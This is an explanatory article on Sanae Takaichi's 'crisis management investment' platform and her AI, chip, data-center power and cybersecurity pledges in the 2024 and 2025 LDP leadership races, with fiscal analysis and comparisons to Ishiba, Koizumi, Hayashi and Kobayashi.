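# Sanae Takaichi's AI and technology platform in the 2024 and 2025 LDP leadership races

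## The two leadership races and the idea of crisis management investment

Sanae Takaichi has been prime minister of Japan since 21 October 2025. She reached the office by winning the presidency of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed the country for most of the time since 1955. She won on her third attempt, after coming third in 2021 and losing a runoff to Shigeru Ishiba in September 2024. Her platform treated artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, energy and cybersecurity as matters of national risk, and proposed that the state pay to reduce that risk. She called this "crisis management investment".

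### How the LDP chooses a leader

A candidate for LDP president must sit in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and needs nominations from 20 fellow LDP legislators. In the first round, each LDP Diet member casts one vote, and the party scales the votes of its dues-paying members to the same total. In 2025 that meant 295 votes from the Diet and 295 from about 916,000 party members. If nobody wins more than half, the top two go to a runoff. The Diet members vote again, but the party members' share shrinks to 47 votes, one for each prefectural chapter. In 2025 Diet members held half of the votes in the first round and 86% in the runoff.

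Takaichi led the first round of the nine-candidate 2024 race with 181 votes, ahead of Ishiba on 154 and Shinjiro Koizumi on 136, but lost the runoff to Ishiba by 215 to 194. Ishiba resigned a year later, after the ruling coalition had lost its majority in both houses over two national elections. On 4 October 2025 Takaichi again led the first round, with 183 votes to Koizumi's 164 and Yoshimasa Hayashi's 134, and beat Koizumi in the runoff by 185 to 156.

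The Diet chooses the prime minister, and because the LDP is usually the largest party there, 26 of its 28 presidents have held the office. In 2025, Takaichi's move from party president to prime minister was less certain than usual. In *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae*, a 2026 transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, she recalled that Komeito, the LDP's coalition partner of 26 years, left the coalition just after she won the party leadership. She went into the Diet vote with a majority in neither house and won narrowly with the help of a new partner, the Japan Innovation Party.

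### Her record as a minister

Takaichi was minister for internal affairs and communications from 2014 to 2017 and from 2019 to 2020. She was minister for economic security from August 2022 to October 2024, and held that post when she ran for the LDP leadership in 2024. Economic security policy aims to protect a country from pressure or disruption through supply chains, technology and infrastructure.

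The job came with science duties but no AI title. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Ministers* (2023) for the August 2022 cabinet also puts Takaichi in charge of science and technology policy, space policy and intellectual property strategy. The office's list for the September 2023 cabinet adds the "Cool Japan" strategy. The government named its first AI minister, Minoru Kiuchi, only after a new AI law took full effect in September 2025, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency, or JST (2025). In Takaichi's own government, the economic security minister holds a separate title for AI strategy, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

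Takaichi dealt with AI as part of her science brief. In a short address in March 2024, *Sanae Takaichi's speech at the 3rd Shinzo Abe Initiative Conference*, she credited generative AI with raising productivity and easing labor shortages, but warned that it could spread disinformation. She pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which Japan had set up in February to study ways of evaluating AI safety, and to guidelines for AI companies due in April. She was concerned there with dangers from AI itself, whereas in her 2025 campaign answers she presented AI as an industry for the state to build up.

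### Where the term came from

Takaichi was using the term "crisis management investment" four years before she won the leadership. Her book *美しく、強く、成長する国へ。* (roughly "Toward a beautiful, strong, growing country") came out in September 2021, the month of her first leadership race. The National Diet Library's catalog summary of the book begins with crisis management investment and growth investment, then goes on to economic security and cybersecurity. Her book on economic security, which some in the party took for an early manifesto, followed in July 2024.

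She meant the idea partly as a change to the program of Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister and her mentor. Abe's "Abenomics" had three "arrows": monetary stimulus, fiscal stimulus and a growth strategy to energize private business. According to the journalist Richard Katz (2025), in *Sanaenomics Ignores Voter Needs*, Takaichi wanted to revive the first two, but in 2021 she made "bold crisis management investment and growth investment" her third. Growth investment covers public and private spending on research, skills, advanced technology and its commercial use. Abe's third arrow gave companies the leading role, while hers has the state invest alongside them in chosen fields.

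The platform's fiscal policy also has a history going back to 2021. In the slides *今求められる、『責任ある積極財政』とは何か*, Kyoto University professor Satoshi Fujii (2025) says he briefed Takaichi on "responsible, proactive fiscal policy" on 10 May 2021. He briefed Abe two weeks later. Fujii uses "responsible" to mean that a government answers for economic growth as well as for its own finances. The debt rule Takaichi later adopted matches his, though the briefing does not prove that she took the phrase from him.

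### How the scheme was meant to work

Takaichi explained the scheme most fully in written answers to the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Walters and Tsujihiro published the answers in *LDP Leadership Election*, in Japanese and in an unofficial English translation, in the week of the 2025 vote.

Takaichi began with Japan's potential growth rate, the rate at which an economy can grow when its workers and capital are normally employed. She wrote that it had been stuck at around 0.5%, compared with about 2% in the United States, 1 to 1.5% in Europe and around 5% in China. Rising prices needed quick relief, she wrote, but low potential growth was the more fundamental problem, and Japan faced it with an aging and shrinking population. A country that cannot count on more workers has to raise its potential growth through more capital or higher productivity.

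Her remedy was state financial support for sectors that the country needs in order to keep its risks down. She named six kinds of security:

- economic security
- food security
- energy security
- health and medical security
- disaster prevention
- national security

Companies, universities and government would work together in each field, and the state would support technological development, capital investment and commercialization. For a new kind of solar cell, that could mean funding the research, then helping to pay for a factory, then helping to find the first customers. If the state subsidizes only research, a technology can succeed in the laboratory without any company in the country producing it.

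She expected lower risk and higher growth to reinforce each other in a "virtuous cycle of crisis management and growth". The link between the two is the weakest part of the text. She wrote that these fields are essential for reducing risk "and therefore represent areas where growth is expected", but she did not explain the "therefore", which is also in the Japanese original. She most likely meant that other countries face the same dangers, so a Japanese firm that solves one of them at home can sell the solution abroad. That is plausible for chips or medicines, but much less so for a grain reserve or a sea wall, which may be well worth having yet add little to output in an ordinary year. Her list includes both food security and disaster prevention.

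Takaichi's second route to growth depended less on the choice of sectors. In *高市新総裁の経済政策はどうなるか？*, an analysis from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute two days after her victory, Takuya Hoshino (2025) read her as favoring a "high-pressure economy", in which the government and the central bank keep demand above what the economy can currently supply and companies respond by investing in more capacity. Katz doubted that this would raise wages. He pointed out that after years of fiscal and monetary stimulus, real wages were no higher than in 1995, although workers' output per hour had grown.

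The definition of crisis management investment has changed slightly since the race. The Cabinet Office's *The Takaichi administration's economic and fiscal policies* (2026) explicitly includes cybersecurity and critical resources. Neither was among the six headings of October 2025, though cybersecurity had been a theme of the 2021 book.

### The limit on borrowing

Takaichi's stated limit on all this spending was the debt-to-GDP ratio, meaning government debt divided by the economy's yearly output. In the Hudson answers, she promised to watch the markets and to "stabilize and reduce" the ratio. Reuters' *Japan PM contender Takaichi to call for income tax cuts, cash payout* (2025), citing the Nikkei newspaper, had already reported that her campaign pledge included gradually reducing it. Three weeks after winning, she turned the aim into a rule in a speech to the Diet, saying that debt should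 grow no faster than the economy.

Suppose that debt is 200 and GDP is 100, so that the ratio is 200%. If GDP grows by 3% in nominal terms, meaning before any adjustment for inflation, it reaches 103. Debt can then also grow by 3%, from 200 to 206, and the ratio stays where it was. The government can borrow 6, which is 6% of the starting GDP, without breaking the rule. If it borrows those 6 and growth turns out differently, the ratio moves:

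| Nominal growth | GDP after a year | Borrowing that keeps the ratio at 200% | Ratio if the government borrows 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 104 | 8 | 198.1% |
| 3% | 103 | 6 | 200.0% |
| 1% | 101 | 2 | 204.0% |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 206.0% |

The government also has to pay interest on the old debt, so not all of the 6 is available for new projects. At an average interest rate of 1%, interest takes 2 and leaves 4. At 3% it takes all 6. In general, the room for borrowing beyond interest costs is the growth rate minus the interest rate, multiplied by the debt. This explains Takaichi's remark, made beside her rivals on 23 September 2025 and quoted in Jiji Press' *Takaichi Differs from LDP Rivals on Fiscal Policy* (2025), that she wanted nominal growth that "outpaces the increase in interest rates". Strictly, growth has to exceed the average rate itself, not its increase.

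Fujii recommends replacing a stricter target, the primary balance, with the debt ratio. The primary balance compares revenue with spending other than debt costs. With the primary balance at zero and interest at 1%, the government in the example could borrow only the 2 it needs for interest, and the debt ratio would fall to about 196%. Under the debt-ratio rule, it could borrow another 4 to spend.

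Because the rule uses nominal growth, inflation can satisfy it even when real growth is weak. Real growth of 0.5% with inflation of 2.5% gives roughly the same 3%, so a steady or falling ratio is no evidence that the investments have raised potential growth. Extra borrowing also requires less additional GDP when debt is already high. With a ratio of 200%, each additional ¥100 of borrowing needs only ¥50 of additional GDP to leave the ratio unchanged. But high debt also makes rising interest rates expensive. At the same ratio, a rise of one percentage point costs 2% of GDP a year once the old bonds have been refinanced.

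Takaichi's plan therefore relied heavily on growth, and her target was ambitious. Bloomberg's *Takaichi Touts Tax Cuts, Cash Payouts in Japan Ruling Party Race* (2025) reported that she promised to pursue growth "to the fullest extent I can" at her campaign launch on 19 September 2025. StratNews Global's *Takaichi Pledges Economic Boost To Restore Japan's Glory As PM Contender* reported that she designed her plan to double the economy within a decade. That would take growth of about 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, the economy would be only 34% larger after ten years, and at 0.5%, which she gave as Japan's potential rate, doubling would take about 139 years.

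The launch coverage left unclear whether the target includes inflation. If it does, and prices rise by 2% a year, real growth of about 5% would be enough to meet it. That is still ten times the potential growth rate she gave for Japan and about the figure she gave for China, so the goal is hard to read as a forecast.

### Objections and her answers

Her critics in the campaign worried most about the bond market. If investors doubt that Japan will control its debt, they demand higher interest, and the room for borrowing in the example above disappears. StratNews Global, drawing on Reuters, called the plan a gamble that could strain bond markets. Jeffrey Hall, a lecturer at Kanda University of International Studies, told the outlet that even members of her own party would resist what they saw as fiscal irresponsibility, and that the effects on the economy could be immediate. Jiji Press reported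 that she disagreed with all four rivals. She was ready to issue bonds "if necessary" to fund measures against rising prices, while Toshimitsu Motegi, a former party secretary-general, urged caution.

At her campaign launch, Takaichi said, "I have never denied the need for fiscal consolidation," but that growth was the important thing. She softened her message on fiscal policy as the race went on. Hoshino observed that she played down her support for loose budgets and kept her distance from opposition demands to cut the consumption tax. Many commentators were comparing her with Liz Truss, the British prime minister whose unfunded tax cuts set off a bond-market crisis in 2022. *Sanae Takaichi*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, attributes the softer message to inflation, which made it harder to win support for further stimulus.

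Some of the alarm was overdone. The Dai-ichi Life Research Institute noted that Ishiba and his predecessor, Fumio Kishida, had also paid for extra budgets with large amounts of deficit bonds, so her doing the same would be "no departure". The larger worry is that the growth may not arrive. Yoshiki Shinke (2025), in *【1分解説】サナエノミクスとは？*, a one-page explainer written a month after the race, warned that the public finances would then deteriorate further and interest rates could jump.

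Takaichi gave her fullest reply as prime minister in November 2025, in the *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae regarding Comprehensive Economic Measures*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Citing the International Monetary Fund, she argued that hasty budget cuts can damage growth and so make debt harder to sustain. That is a fair argument against cutting too fast, but it does not address Shinke's case, in which the government has already spent the money and growth stays low.

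Shinke thought Takaichi's whole program would depend on whether spending to reduce risk also raises growth. Her campaign answer was to promise support at every stage up to commercialization, which at least addresses a common way for such projects to fail. In the Hudson answers, she did not say how to judge whether a project had paid off or when the state would stop funding it.

The sharpest criticism of the state's record in choosing industries came after the vote. Katz argued that Japanese industrial policy worked when it sped up what markets were already doing, as with cars and electronics, and failed when the state tried to stand in for private business. His examples of failure include the fifth-generation computer project, the fast-breeder reactor and Rapidus, the state-backed chipmaker. It was too early to call Rapidus a failure in November 2025, since its target for mass production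 was 2027, but the older examples remain valid. In *高市政権の「骨太の方針」の成否は成長投資、危機管理投資の結果次第* (2026), a June report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, Mitsumaru Kumagai wrote that industrial policy goes wrong because officials lack the information to pick the right industries, companies compete in lobbying, and public money goes to investments that firms would have made anyway. He called for an objective system that ranks projects by cost and benefit.

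Takaichi partly answered this objection by proposing to choose sectors by the risk they reduce. There is a reasonable case for this. No single company bears all the harm from a national shortage of chips or medicines, so companies left to themselves will invest too little in preventing one. A government that invests for this reason does not need to be better than investors at spotting profits. But the criterion does little to protect against lobbying, because almost any industry can present itself as essential to one of six kinds of security. The English version of her own list of examples is open-ended, with "and more" after 13 entries that range from AI to shipbuilding.

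## What the pledges said about AI, semiconductors, data centers and cybersecurity

Most of Takaichi's documented technology pledges date from 2025. In the 2024 race, technology was one of several broad themes. At her launch on 9 September, she promised to build up Japan's strength in diplomacy, defense, the economy, technology, intelligence and human capital, according to a news report reposted in Boston Global Forum's *Takaichi, World Leader in AIWS Award Recipient, makes 2nd bid* (2024). The same six themes appear in *国力研究* (roughly "Studies in national power"), a book she edited from the sessions of her study group of legislators and experts. Its publisher, Sankei Shimbun Shuppan, promoted it that August as the likely basis of her campaign pledges.

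Bloomberg's *Japan’s Takaichi Touts Spending as She Enters Leadership Race* (2024) described a plan for "strategic fiscal spending" and ideas for making Japan more resilient to disasters and security risks, including through food and energy security. The Japan Times's report on the launch listed crisis management, food supply, energy resources, health and medicine, and cybersecurity among her topics. So cybersecurity is the only one of this section's four technologies that the launch coverage names.

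Takaichi may well have discussed AI, chips and data centers in her 2024 announcement. The Japan Times called it "heavily laden with detailed policy proposals", and news reports reduce a long press conference to a few paragraphs. But these reports don't show that she had already made her 2025 pledges on those subjects in 2024.

### AI and semiconductors

By October 2025, AI and semiconductors came first on Takaichi's list of industries for crisis management investment. The list appears in a note to the Hudson answers that Walters and Tsujihiro published. The other industries are perovskite solar cells, digital technology, quantum technology, nuclear fusion, materials, biotechnology, aerospace, shipbuilding, drug discovery and advanced medicine, disaster prevention, and defense. The Japanese original labels the industries as examples and lists "AI and semiconductors" as one entry, which the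 English translation splits in two.

Pairing AI with semiconductors makes some sense, since advanced AI runs on advanced chips. But as a spending plan it leaves a lot open, because a government could put nearly all the money into chip factories and still say it had funded "AI and semiconductors". The two industries need very different kinds of help. A factory for leading-edge chips costs trillions of yen, takes years to build, and then needs customers who will commit to its process. An AI developer needs data, researchers and computing power, much of which it can rent from abroad.

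In the Hudson answers, Takaichi gave no amounts or production targets for either industry and named no companies, though Rapidus, the state-backed chipmaker, was the obvious example. Her promise of support at every stage, from research to commercialization, would have mattered a good deal to Rapidus. The state was already helping to pay for its technology and factory. Winning orders was harder, because chip designers had established suppliers, above all TSMC of Taiwan. It is unclear from her answers whether Takaichi meant to help with that, for instance by having public bodies buy products that contain Rapidus chips.

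The missing figures also make it hard to tell how much of this was new. In November 2024, Ishiba's government had announced a framework of more than ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and semiconductors up to fiscal 2030, which whoever won in 2025 would inherit. Listing the two industries first could have meant increasing that support or only continuing it.

Takaichi made a firmer pledge on screening foreign investment in the 2025 race than in 2024. According to Bloomberg, she thought in 2024 that Japan should consider its own version of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which vets foreign investments for risks to national security. A year later she promised to create a screening committee, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Joins LDP Leadership Race* (2025).

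Neither report ties the committee to chips or AI, but it would complement subsidies. If the state pays to develop a chip material and a foreign rival then buys the company, Japan loses control of technology it funded. The finance ministry and the ministry responsible for each industry already shared the work of screening such deals under Japan's foreign exchange law, so the committee would mainly improve coordination and expertise.

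AI and chips were not prominent in the day-to-day coverage of her 2025 campaign. Jiji's report on the campaign launch mentions investment in crisis management and "growth areas" without naming a technology. In a later interview, Jiji Press' *LDP Candidate Takaichi Focuses on Constitution, Security* (2025), she discussed possible coalition partners, help with rising prices, and the constitution. She said a coalition partner's attitude would matter on subjects including economic growth strategy.

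### Data centers and the power to run them

Takaichi treated data centers mainly as an electricity issue. She wanted to install "next-generation innovative reactors" near data centers and industrial parks in the late 2020s and to use a fusion reactor in the mid-2030s, according to Argus Media's *Japan’s ruling LDP names Sanae Takaichi as president* (2025). She also wanted to restart existing reactors while prioritizing safety and local consent.

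The reports of her 2024 launch mention energy security but no comparable pledge on data centers. The Japan Times (2025) noted, without giving a date, that she had "previously" called for complete energy self-sufficiency through next-generation reactors. Her enthusiasm for new reactors therefore predates the 2025 race, but the link to data centers is documented only from that race.

The argument for putting data centers and reactors together is that a data center draws power day and night, and a reactor runs best at constant output. If they stand side by side, the operator needs less capacity on long-distance transmission lines, which can take longer to build than the data center. A small 300-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time would produce about 2.4 terawatt-hours a year, enough for two data centers that each draw 100 megawatts around the clock, with some left over for a nearby factory.

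The data centers need another source of power for the other 10% of the time. Japanese reactors stop for regular inspections and can also shut down without warning. The site would still need a second reactor, a lot of backup generation, or a grid connection large enough to carry the full load, so building next to the reactor saves less than the yearly totals suggest.

Location is another difficulty. Most of Japan's data centers are around Tokyo and Osaka, and under the country's nuclear emergency guidelines, local governments prepare evacuation plans for the area within about 30 kilometers of a conventional nuclear plant. Near either city, that could mean planning to evacuate millions of people. Regulators might accept a smaller zone for a small reactor with a safer design, but they would first have to settle the rules. It would probably be easier to build new data centers near existing nuclear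 plants, which already have land, power lines and some local acceptance.

#### The late-2020s date for new reactors

"Next-generation innovative reactor" is an official Japanese category. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry includes five types in its draft development roadmap:

- advanced light-water reactors, which are today's designs with stronger safety features built in from the start
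- small light-water reactors
- fast reactors, which can use plutonium and more of the energy in uranium
- high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which can also supply heat to industry
- fusion reactors

The advanced light-water reactor is the closest to existing technology. It adds features such as cooling that works without electricity or human action, and a "core catcher" to hold molten fuel after a severe accident. But according to the ministry's summary of the roadmap, the industry and the regulator are still discussing how the new safety features relate to existing standards. A company needs to know what the regulator will require before it can finalize a design, apply for approval and start building.

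Takaichi's target date left just over four years between her victory in October 2025 and the end of 2029. Units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, among the fastest large reactors ever built, took about four years in the 1990s from first concrete to commercial operation, and their builders had finished the design and obtained a license before that. A new type of reactor that began licensing in 2025 could not realistically have supplied a data center by 2029.

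The reactor type that best suits a data center is also not the closest to construction in Japan. Advanced light-water designs are mostly large units meant for the national grid. The ministry cites progress on small light-water reactors as a reason for revising its roadmap, but that progress took place abroad. Importing a foreign design might save development time, but the Japanese regulator would still have to review it, including its earthquake resistance.

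A more generous reading is that "install" meant choosing sites or starting preparatory work, which would be achievable but would not produce any electricity this decade. In August 2026, ten months into her premiership, Takaichi was still describing the reactors as something to prepare for. She said at a meeting recorded by the Prime Minister's Office that the government would strengthen NEDO, its energy and industrial technology agency, to bring about their "early introduction". The energy package adopted that day calls for the maximum use of nuclear power, according to *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* (Ohno, 2026).

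Restarting existing reactors could help data centers sooner than the rest of Takaichi's nuclear policy because the plants are already built, though each restart depends on the regulator, the courts and local politics. Solar power is also quick to build, but she opposed installing more foreign-made panels. She preferred perovskite cells, a thin, flexible type first developed in Japan, which manufacturers were only beginning to produce in quantity. There may be good security reasons to avoid depending on imported panels, but doing so slows the growth of electricity supply during the years when new data centers need it.

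#### The mid-2030s date for fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, whereas existing reactors split heavy ones. Takaichi knew the subject from her time as science minister. Cabinet Office minutes list her among the government participants at a meeting of the office's fusion strategy panel on 20 August 2024, less than three weeks before she entered that year's race. Her participation was part of her job and is not evidence that she made a campaign pledge on fusion in 2024.

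Her mid-2030s date resembles a target that predates her 2025 campaign. In June 2025, the Ishiba government revised its fusion strategy to aim to demonstrate power generation in the 2030s. A demonstration only has to show that a machine can produce some electricity, while a power station has to produce much more than it consumes, for months at a time and at a price customers will pay.

In an August 2026 briefing, the Cabinet Office describes fusion development as moving from scientific feasibility to technical feasibility, then to economic feasibility and practical use. It places Japan at the technical feasibility stage and hopes to have practical use in sight by mid-century. On that timetable, a fusion plant might generate some power in a test in the mid-2030s, but data center operators could not plan around it.

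Japan's education and science ministry held the first meeting of a task force on fusion components on 9 November 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The task force will draw up strategies for the fuel cycle, reactor materials, remote maintenance and the equipment that heats the plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place. The fuel cycle work includes the "blanket", a layer around the plasma that captures heat and breeds tritium, one of the two fuels in most designs. Tritium is scarce in nature, so a commercial plant that uses it would have to make its own.

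The international record is also discouraging. ITER, the large experimental reactor in France to which Japan contributes major components, has been delayed repeatedly. In 2024 its managers proposed starting operation with the full fuel mixture in 2039, and it will not generate electricity. Private companies, including several Japanese startups, hope to move faster with smaller machines, and one of those startups could still beat the official timetable.

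The legal questions around fusion may be easier to settle than the engineering. On 25 November 2026, a committee of the lower house submitted a bill that would exempt fusion devices that do not use nuclear fuel material from Japan's reactor regulation law, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The bill would also require the government to adopt a basic plan for fusion. Clearer rules could help companies raise money and choose sites for a demonstration, but they would not shorten the work on materials or tritium.

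### Cybersecurity and active cyber defense

Coverage of Takaichi's 2024 launch lists cybersecurity as a topic but gives no details of what she proposed. In 2025 she discussed it as part of defense, promising in the Hudson answers to develop long-range missiles and respond to newer kinds of warfare, including cyberattacks, drones, "AI weapons" and operations in space and the electromagnetic spectrum. The published Japanese text has only "weapons", but "AI" was most likely dropped by accident, since "GDP" is also missing from the next sentence.

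Takaichi did not explain what responding to AI weapons would involve. It could mean buying them, defending against them, or agreeing with other countries to limit their use. The first two are more likely because she made the remark in a passage about acquiring new capabilities. Her list of industries does not name cybersecurity, though she may have meant "digital" to include it.

Between the two races, Japan passed a law allowing active cyber defense, which means monitoring communications data and disabling attackers' servers to stop a serious attack before it does damage. The government had committed to this in its National Security Strategy of December 2022, one of the three documents on which Takaichi based her defense answer in 2025.

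Officials were already drafting the cybersecurity bill during the 2024 race, according to an essay by Taro Kono, then digital minister and a rival candidate. The Hudson Institute published it that September in *New LDP Leadership and The Future of Japan’s Foreign Policy*, with essays by two other candidates, Ishiba and Kato. Kono wrote that Japan would have to improve its cybersecurity greatly if it wanted to join the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Diet enacted the law on 16 May 2025, when Ishiba was prime minister and Takaichi was outside the cabinet. It was to take effect in stages by 2027.

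The law works in three steps:

1. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, railways and banks, report intrusions to the government, which shares information about threats with them.
2. The government collects data on communications that pass between Japan and other countries, or through Japan from one foreign country to another. Software picks out technical details such as internet addresses and commands, and discards the rest. Officials may not use this power to read the text of messages or to collect communications that stay within Japan.
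3. If the government finds a server that attackers are using for a serious attack, the police can enter it remotely and disable it. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to do so when the attack is especially sophisticated and comes from abroad.

Suppose attackers have taken over thousands of home routers and control them from one server, ready to flood a power company's network with traffic. Before the law, the company could strengthen its defenses and the police could investigate, but breaking into the server would have been illegal. Under the new law, the government can spot the server's commands in internet traffic and shut the server down before the attack begins.

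The main domestic objection concerns privacy, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Lawmakers responded with the limits on data and an independent commission that must approve the monitoring. The commission must also approve action against a server in advance, except in an emergency, when the authorities can inform it afterwards.

Attackers often work through machines that belong to someone else. Disabling such a machine abroad could disrupt an innocent business, and the host country might regard the intrusion as a violation of its sovereignty. But waiting to be certain who owns the machine could give the attackers the time they need.

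By the 2025 race the legal powers were largely settled, and the next government had to find the staff and equipment to use them. In 2024 Kono had already pointed to the shortage of trained people. Takaichi did not mention the law in the Hudson answers, but Jiji Press reported that she pledged an anti-espionage law at her 2025 launch. Such a law could help against insiders who pass secrets to another country, which monitoring servers does little to prevent.

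### Safety and regulation of AI

None of Takaichi's documented pledges deals with the risks of AI itself. In the Hudson answers she mentioned AI only twice, as an industry to support and as a kind of weapon. She did not discuss testing AI systems for safety, regulating them or limiting the harm they cause. These subjects are also absent from Jiji's launch report and interview and from Argus Media's account of her 2025 policies. For 2024, they are missing from Bloomberg's report, The Japan Times' list of her topics and the report reposted by the Boston Global Forum, even though the forum had given her an award named after its AI World Society project.

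This is better evidence of her campaign priorities than of her views. The Hudson Institute asked six questions, none about AI, and a reporter covering a leadership race has little reason to include a remark on safety testing. She had also warned about AI and disinformation in March 2024, while she was a minister.

The omission fits the logic of crisis management investment, in which the danger is that Japan might have too little AI of its own and come to depend on others. Subsidies for the AI industry do not reduce the separate danger of a powerful system misleading its users or escaping its operators' control, unless they come with conditions.

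Takaichi had an obvious occasion to address AI regulation in the 2025 race. The AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 law on AI research, development and use, had taken full effect only weeks before the vote. It sets no penalties for AI companies and requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan, so the winner would decide how much the first plan relied on voluntary cooperation.

After taking office, Takaichi returned to the subject in remarks prepared for an international AI summit in February 2026 and published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. She called for minimizing AI's risks, including those to information security, and said trustworthiness was the key to doing so. She pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023 to set international norms for generative AI. She said it had the support of 60 countries and regions.

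## How her technology pledges compared with those of Ishiba, Koizumi and Hayashi

Takaichi ran against Shigeru Ishiba only in 2024, and by the 2025 race he was the outgoing prime minister. Shinjiro Koizumi and Yoshimasa Hayashi ran both times. In 2025 they were in Ishiba's cabinet, which made it awkward for them to promise a break with his policies. Takayuki Kobayashi, whose platform came closest to Takaichi's, also ran both times.

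The table compares the five on four questions. Ishiba's column also covers his first two months in office, because he wrote little about technology as a candidate.

| | Takaichi (2025) | Ishiba (2024) | Koizumi (2025) | Hayashi (2025) | Kobayashi (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lower national risks, raise growth | Revive the regions, raise incomes | Raise wages and productivity | Raise real wages, save labor | Build up economic strength and security |
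| Leading sectors | AI and semiconductors | AI and semiconductors | No technology singled out | Green industry, digital, content | Semiconductors, cars, green industry |
| Who pays | The state at every stage, within a debt-to-GDP limit | Over ¥10 trillion from the state, more from companies | Mainly companies | Green bonds and companies | The state first, then companies |
| Power for data centers | New reactors nearby, fusion later | Renewable and nuclear power in the regions | No specific pledge reported | No specific pledge; backed hydrogen and ammonia | Restarted and new reactors, domestic renewables |

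### What technology policy was for

Ishiba's 2024 campaign essay, in the Hudson Institute collection by Kono and colleagues, is about an Asian version of NATO and a more equal alliance with the United States. He did not mention AI, chips or data centers in it. The institute had asked about foreign policy, which partly explains the omission, but another candidate, Katsunobu Kato, answered the same request with a plan that included AI and new industries.

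As prime minister, Ishiba tied technology to the revival of Japan's regions, which are losing people to Tokyo. In his first policy speech, he called local regions "the main drivers of growth". Eight weeks later he told the Diet that more factories and data centers were moving to the regions to use low-carbon electricity. According to BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site, his policy document also proposed using blockchain to get better prices for local food and tourism. In a leaflet for his 2020 leadership campaign, he had already promised support for AI research and said he wanted the "fourth industrial revolution" to begin in the regions.

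Data centers are a doubtful way to revive a region, however. They bring construction work and tax revenue, but need few staff once built. A chip factory employs far more people and attracts suppliers.

Koizumi centered his campaign launch on pay and productivity, according to Reuters' *Japan PM contender Koizumi vows wage hikes to counter inflation* (2025), and The Japan Times reported that he aimed to raise the average yearly wage by ¥1 million by fiscal 2030. Hideo Kumano, chief economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, calculated in *小泉進次郎候補の経済政策* (2025) that pay would have to rise by 3.2% a year from the 2024 average of ¥4.78 million, compared with 2.4% a year since 2020. Kumano liked the goal but thought the growth strategy behind it was thin. He also found the candidates' talk of using AI to address labor shortages rather abstract.

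In 2024 Koizumi proposed easing the rules on dismissing workers, his most radical economic idea. Kumano thought this was brave and regretted that Koizumi dropped it in 2025. The proposal is relevant to AI because a company gains little from automating part of its work if it keeps everyone in the same jobs, while smaller firms still cannot find staff. Kumano preferred that the state support transfers and secondments to those firms, with paid dismissal as a last resort. None of Takaichi's documented technology pledges addresses this problem.

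Hayashi also put wages first. In the answers that Walters and Tsujihiro published, he promised to make real wage growth of about 1% a lasting trend. He said small companies were raising pay because they had to, not because they were growing. He proposed to subsidize labor-saving investment, help these companies pass on costs, and encourage mergers and business successions. The 1% figure was already a goal in the Cabinet Secretariat's *新しい資本主義のグランドデザイン及び実行計画 2025年改訂版* (2025), the Ishiba government's economic plan of that June.

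Hayashi mentioned AI as rarely as Takaichi did in her answers, but he was more concerned with how people would use it and live with it, while she was more concerned with whether Japan would produce it. He presented AI first as part of a digital transformation that saves labor and raises profits, and then as something that could replace workers. He wanted schools to teach resilience, creativity, leadership and communication, which he thought generative AI was less likely to replace.

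### Which sectors came first

Ishiba and Takaichi largely agreed on which sectors to promote. In November 2024 Ishiba named AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, space, fusion power and green transformation as fields where Japan had great potential. Green transformation, or GX, is the government's term for cutting emissions in ways that also build up industry. The other five fields appear among the 13 industries that Takaichi listed a year later. He also wanted semiconductor supply chains to return to Japan for economic security, as she did. Her additions, such as shipbuilding, drug discovery and defense, reflect her emphasis on national risk.

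Hayashi's choices were more unusual. He began with green investment, moved on to digital technology, and then praised the content industry, which includes anime and games. He mentioned semiconductors only to say that content exports were close to overtaking chip exports. He hoped that Japan would create "the Google of tomorrow" and promised more help for startups and for companies that lead narrow global markets. Such businesses need far less capital than a chip factory, but they do not reduce Japan's dependence on imported chips.

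The Asia Business Daily's *"Fun Cool Sexy" Koizumi Aims to Become Japan's Youngest Prime Minister* reported that Koizumi wanted to raise total domestic investment to ¥135 trillion. Kumano described this as an increase of ¥135 trillion, probably by mistake. Kato had put capital investment at ¥100 trillion in 2024, so an increase of that size would more than double it in about six years. Either figure is a target for total investment, which leaves companies to choose the sectors, whereas Takaichi wanted the state to choose them.

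### Who would pay

Ishiba's government pledged the largest public sum for AI and chips. In a speech on 29 November 2024, published by the Government of Japan, Ishiba said the state would provide over ¥10 trillion for the two sectors by fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion of this was for subsidies and research contracts, and at least ¥4 trillion was for financing, such as equity stakes and loan guarantees. He expected total public and private investment to exceed ¥50 trillion over ten years.

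Spread evenly over the seven fiscal years from 2024 to 2030, ¥10 trillion is about ¥1.4 trillion a year. If the state added nothing more, companies would have to invest about four yen for every yen of public money. Financing costs the state less than a subsidy of the same size if the company succeeds, because the state can recover the money, but it can lose the whole amount if the company fails.

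Ishiba said he would not issue deficit-covering bonds for the plan. Takaichi was generally more willing to borrow, but she gave no figure comparable to his.

Hayashi relied on another program already under way, the ¥20 trillion of GX transition bonds. Ishiba expected these bonds to lead to more than ¥150 trillion of public and private investment. The government sells them to pay for green investment early and plans to repay them from later charges on carbon emissions, so users of fossil fuels would eventually bear much of the cost. Takaichi's answers included no comparable charge.

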